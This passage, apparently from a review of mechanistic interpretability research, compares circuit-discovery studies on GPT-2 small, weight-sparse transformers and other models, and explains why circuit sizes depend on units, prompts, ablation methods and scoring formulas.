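For the name task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified, but it lacks three of their eight backup heads. Senthil Kumar replaced the signal that determines which name later heads avoid with the signal from another prompt. The answer changed as the published explanation predicts in 93.0% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the unmodified circuit and 64.5% for the whole unmodified model.

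The paper presents this as evidence that the known mechanism survived. It also suggests that the retrained circuit matches the textbook explanation more closely than GPT-2 small does, perhaps because the original model has other ways of computing the answer. If so, someone who studied only the condensed circuit would get too simple a picture of the original model.

A direct check would be to run the condensed edges with the adapter switched off. If the circuit fails, its small size is a property of the retrained model. Many of these circuits would probably fail, since the circuits were much larger when the weights stayed fixed. This matters much more to someone who wants to explain a model already in use than to someone who plans to use the retrained one.

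### Models trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models to have small circuits. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They train the models on Python code and test them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

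Their units are very small. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the running list. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find a circuit, the researchers give each node a switch. Turning it off mean-ablates the node, which replaces its activation with its average over the training text. They train the switches to reduce both task error and the number of nodes left on, then look for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the typical probability of the right answer is e^(−0.15), or about 86%. Before measuring the loss, they rescale and shift the circuit's logits to fit the task, but they aren't sure this step is justified.

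At the same loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicts code about equally well. Some of this difference may come from how edges are defined. In a dense model, 20 channels feeding 20 neurons form 400 edges, but if each neuron in a sparse model takes input from only four of those channels, the same number of nodes has 80 edges. This leaves fewer connections to trace, but only a count of nodes would show whether the sparse model also uses fewer parts.

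The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect to train a leading model this way.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To see whether people could understand the circuits, they studied three tasks' circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They removed leftover nodes and tested their descriptions of the remaining nodes by patching. They had picked these tasks because the circuits looked simple, so a typical circuit might take longer.

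The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make a flat list look nested, while a very long nested list should dilute the signal and look flat. The full model made both mistakes, and similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists.

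These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size is, because they concern new kinds of prompts and the researchers tested them on the full model. The size is also less certain than the published diagram suggests. The diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, along with the 1,217 edges that connect them to the rest of the network.

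### Small circuits that the full model does not use

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories, this time measuring circuit size in nodes. The sparse models' circuits were smaller than the dense model's on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest. The circuits also looked interpretable, but further tests showed that some of them didn't match what the full model was doing.

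The search can assemble a small circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have. In the original task, the model reads a phrase about someone called Rita or Leo and predicts "she" or "he". The researcher made a nonsense version in which the required answers were "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. There is no reason to expect a model trained on stories to have a mechanism for this, but the search found a circuit with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the original task. The circuit's loss was below 0.05, which means it typically gave the required word a probability above 95%.

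On the sensible task, a head in the full model attends strongly to the name. The circuit contained none of the nodes that control where this head attends, so in the circuit the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names. It therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

Some nodes behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. In the circuit but not in the full model, a second node tracked the gender of the first of two names, and a third distinguished questions from statements. Labels based on the circuit's activations would be wrong for the full model in all three cases.

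A small circuit can do well on the prompts used to find it but behave differently from the full model on new ones. The researcher also used a version of the name task with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every search prompt had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the one that doesn't match the second. The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits got almost every prompt with two names of the same gender wrong, so they must have relied on the second name. The full model got 81% of those prompts right. Testing a circuit on a few such prompts would reveal the problem.

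Normalisation partly explains why the circuits are so small. Removing nodes makes the numbers in the running list smaller overall, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller value. A node that contributes 1 to a list with an overall size of 10 contributes 0.1 after normalisation, but 0.5 if pruning reduces the overall size to 2. A few weak nodes can then seem to produce the answer alone. When the researcher fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They also behaved better on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the divisors isn't a complete solution.

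Earlier experiments with image models suggest why such a search can succeed without finding a real mechanism. Researchers took networks with random weights, trained only a mask that chose which parts to keep, and got good performance. Because the weights were random, the ability must have come from the choice of parts. A network with n nodes has 2ⁿ possible masks, and choosing among them can amount to a form of training. A low loss and a small size therefore can't distinguish a real circuit from a spurious one, though this doesn't mean that every circuit found in a trained model is spurious.

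The criticism applies less directly to the original experiments because the replication used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The researcher later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although its circuits for matching a pronoun to a name had around 100 nodes.

Gao and colleagues considered a related worry, that mean ablation might make their models look more interpretable than they were. They argued that this was unlikely because unusual activations should harm a circuit much more often than help it. The nonsense task is a counterexample for zero ablation, and repeating it with mean ablation would test their argument fairly.

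They also ablated their circuits in the full model, and performance collapsed. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but the nodes could still play different roles in the circuit and the full model. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces an excluded node's value with any value it takes on ordinary text. For now, the successful predictions about brackets are good evidence for that one circuit, but the sixteenfold difference in size needs to be reproduced with a search whose circuits pass stricter tests.

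### A perfect circuit that explains nothing

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) points out that the definition of a circuit does not specify how finely to divide the model. The graph can be as coarse as an input and an output joined by a single edge that stands for the whole model, or as fine as a record of every step of the compiled machine code.

The one-edge graph passes all the tests described so far. Its faithfulness is 1, its complement score is 0, and no smaller circuit works. But it shows only that the model turns inputs into outputs. The machine-code graph has the opposite problem, since each step is simple but there are too many for anyone to read.

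Real circuits lie between these extremes. Counting a circuit's parts doesn't measure how much computation each part contains. One MLP in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights and one attention head has about 200,000, but each counts as one node. The three-edge circuits that Senthil Kumar found in Gemma 3 1B depend on all the computation inside the heads and MLPs they connect. They also depend on an adapter with 13 million parameters, which the edge count doesn't include.

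Some nodes can also be harder to describe than others of the same kind. A neuron that is either on or off needs only one label, but a node in the bracket model has three meaningful activation levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, and a full explanation has to cover all three. Ten features with clear meanings may be easier to understand than five that each respond to several unrelated things.

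To account for this, researchers could test what people can do with the circuit. They could give readers the diagram and its labels, then ask them to predict the full model's answers on new prompts or the effect of an ablation. This test takes more work than counting edges, but the one-edge circuit would fail it.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

Making more attempts can also help a search find smaller circuits. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They have another model write nine paraphrases of the question, rank the edges separately for each of the ten versions, and build a circuit of the same size from each ranking. They test all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the best score.

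On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.2 1B, this method reached an average score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges. A single ranking needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to do as well.

Some of the improvement could come from luck, because adding another attempt cannot lower the best score. If the scores of ten circuits were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would average 0.5, but the best of the ten would average 10/11, or about 0.91. The number of edges needed to reach a given score therefore depends partly on the number of attempts.

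Wu and Barez checked whether the circuits were coincidental. For one prompt from the name task, they compared several circuits of 500 edges and found that all of them shared 66 edges, while random circuits of that size would share almost none. This overlap is only limited evidence against coincidence, because any method that ranks edges for similar prompts should produce similar lists, and the less faithful circuits also contained the 66 edges.

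A second experiment is more convincing. It used 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias. Removing gender-related features found through the best circuits reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for features found through the worst circuits, so the score gives some indication of a circuit's usefulness. The score still needs to be checked on new material, such as a new paraphrase or a different counterfactual prompt.

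### What must match before two counts are comparable

Two circuit sizes are comparable only if five things are the same:

- **The unit**, including whether token positions count separately and which parts stay on without being counted.
- **The prompts**, because a wider range of prompts may need more of the model.
- **The target**, such as one logit or the difference between two.
- **The ablation**, including the source of the replacement values.
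- **The required score**, including its formula.

The formula matters because the same circuit can pass on one score and fail on another. Wu and Barez use a score that, like CMD, counts any distance from 1 against the circuit:

score = max(0, 1 − |1 − faithfulness|)

One of their circuits had a faithfulness of 1.32, so its score by this formula was 0.68. It would meet a minimum of 0.80 on faithfulness but not on the formula's score.

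The studies in this section differ on most of these points, and also in whether they change the model's weights:

| Study | What it counts | Ablation | Requirement | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Individual weights | Mean | Loss of 0.15 | Trained to be sparse |
| The 2026 replication | Neurons and channels | Mostly zero | Varying loss | Trained to be sparse |
| Senthil Kumar | Edges between heads and MLPs | Counterfactual | Accuracy within 5 points | Retrained |
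| Wu and Barez | Edges between heads and MLPs | Counterfactual | Best score at a fixed size | Unchanged |

Even the two studies that count edges between heads and MLPs define those edges differently. In Senthil Kumar's graph, all the heads in a layer share one input, so GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges instead of 32,491. Each edge into attention in this graph corresponds to 36 edges in the larger one.

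The condensed name circuit has 58 edges, and about 17 of them run from heads to the output. If all the others ran into attention, the same circuit would have 41 · 36 + 17 = 1,493 edges in the larger graph. Its lower edge count is therefore not evidence that it is smaller than the 402-edge ACDC circuit for the same task.

Changing one condition can reverse a ranking of methods by circuit size. Suppose two methods search the same model for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.80. The method that finds the smaller circuit under one ablation may find the larger one under another, even if the unit, prompts, target and required score stay the same.

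| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the smallest circuit that passes with mean ablation | 40 | 90 |
| Its faithfulness with mean ablation | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Its faithfulness with counterfactual ablation | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Edges in the smallest circuit that passes with counterfactual ablation | 140 | 90 |

With mean ablation, circuit A is less than half the size of circuit B. With counterfactual ablation, circuit A fails until its method adds 100 edges, while circuit B passes unchanged and is now the smaller of the two. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether a paper reports only the first row or only the last.
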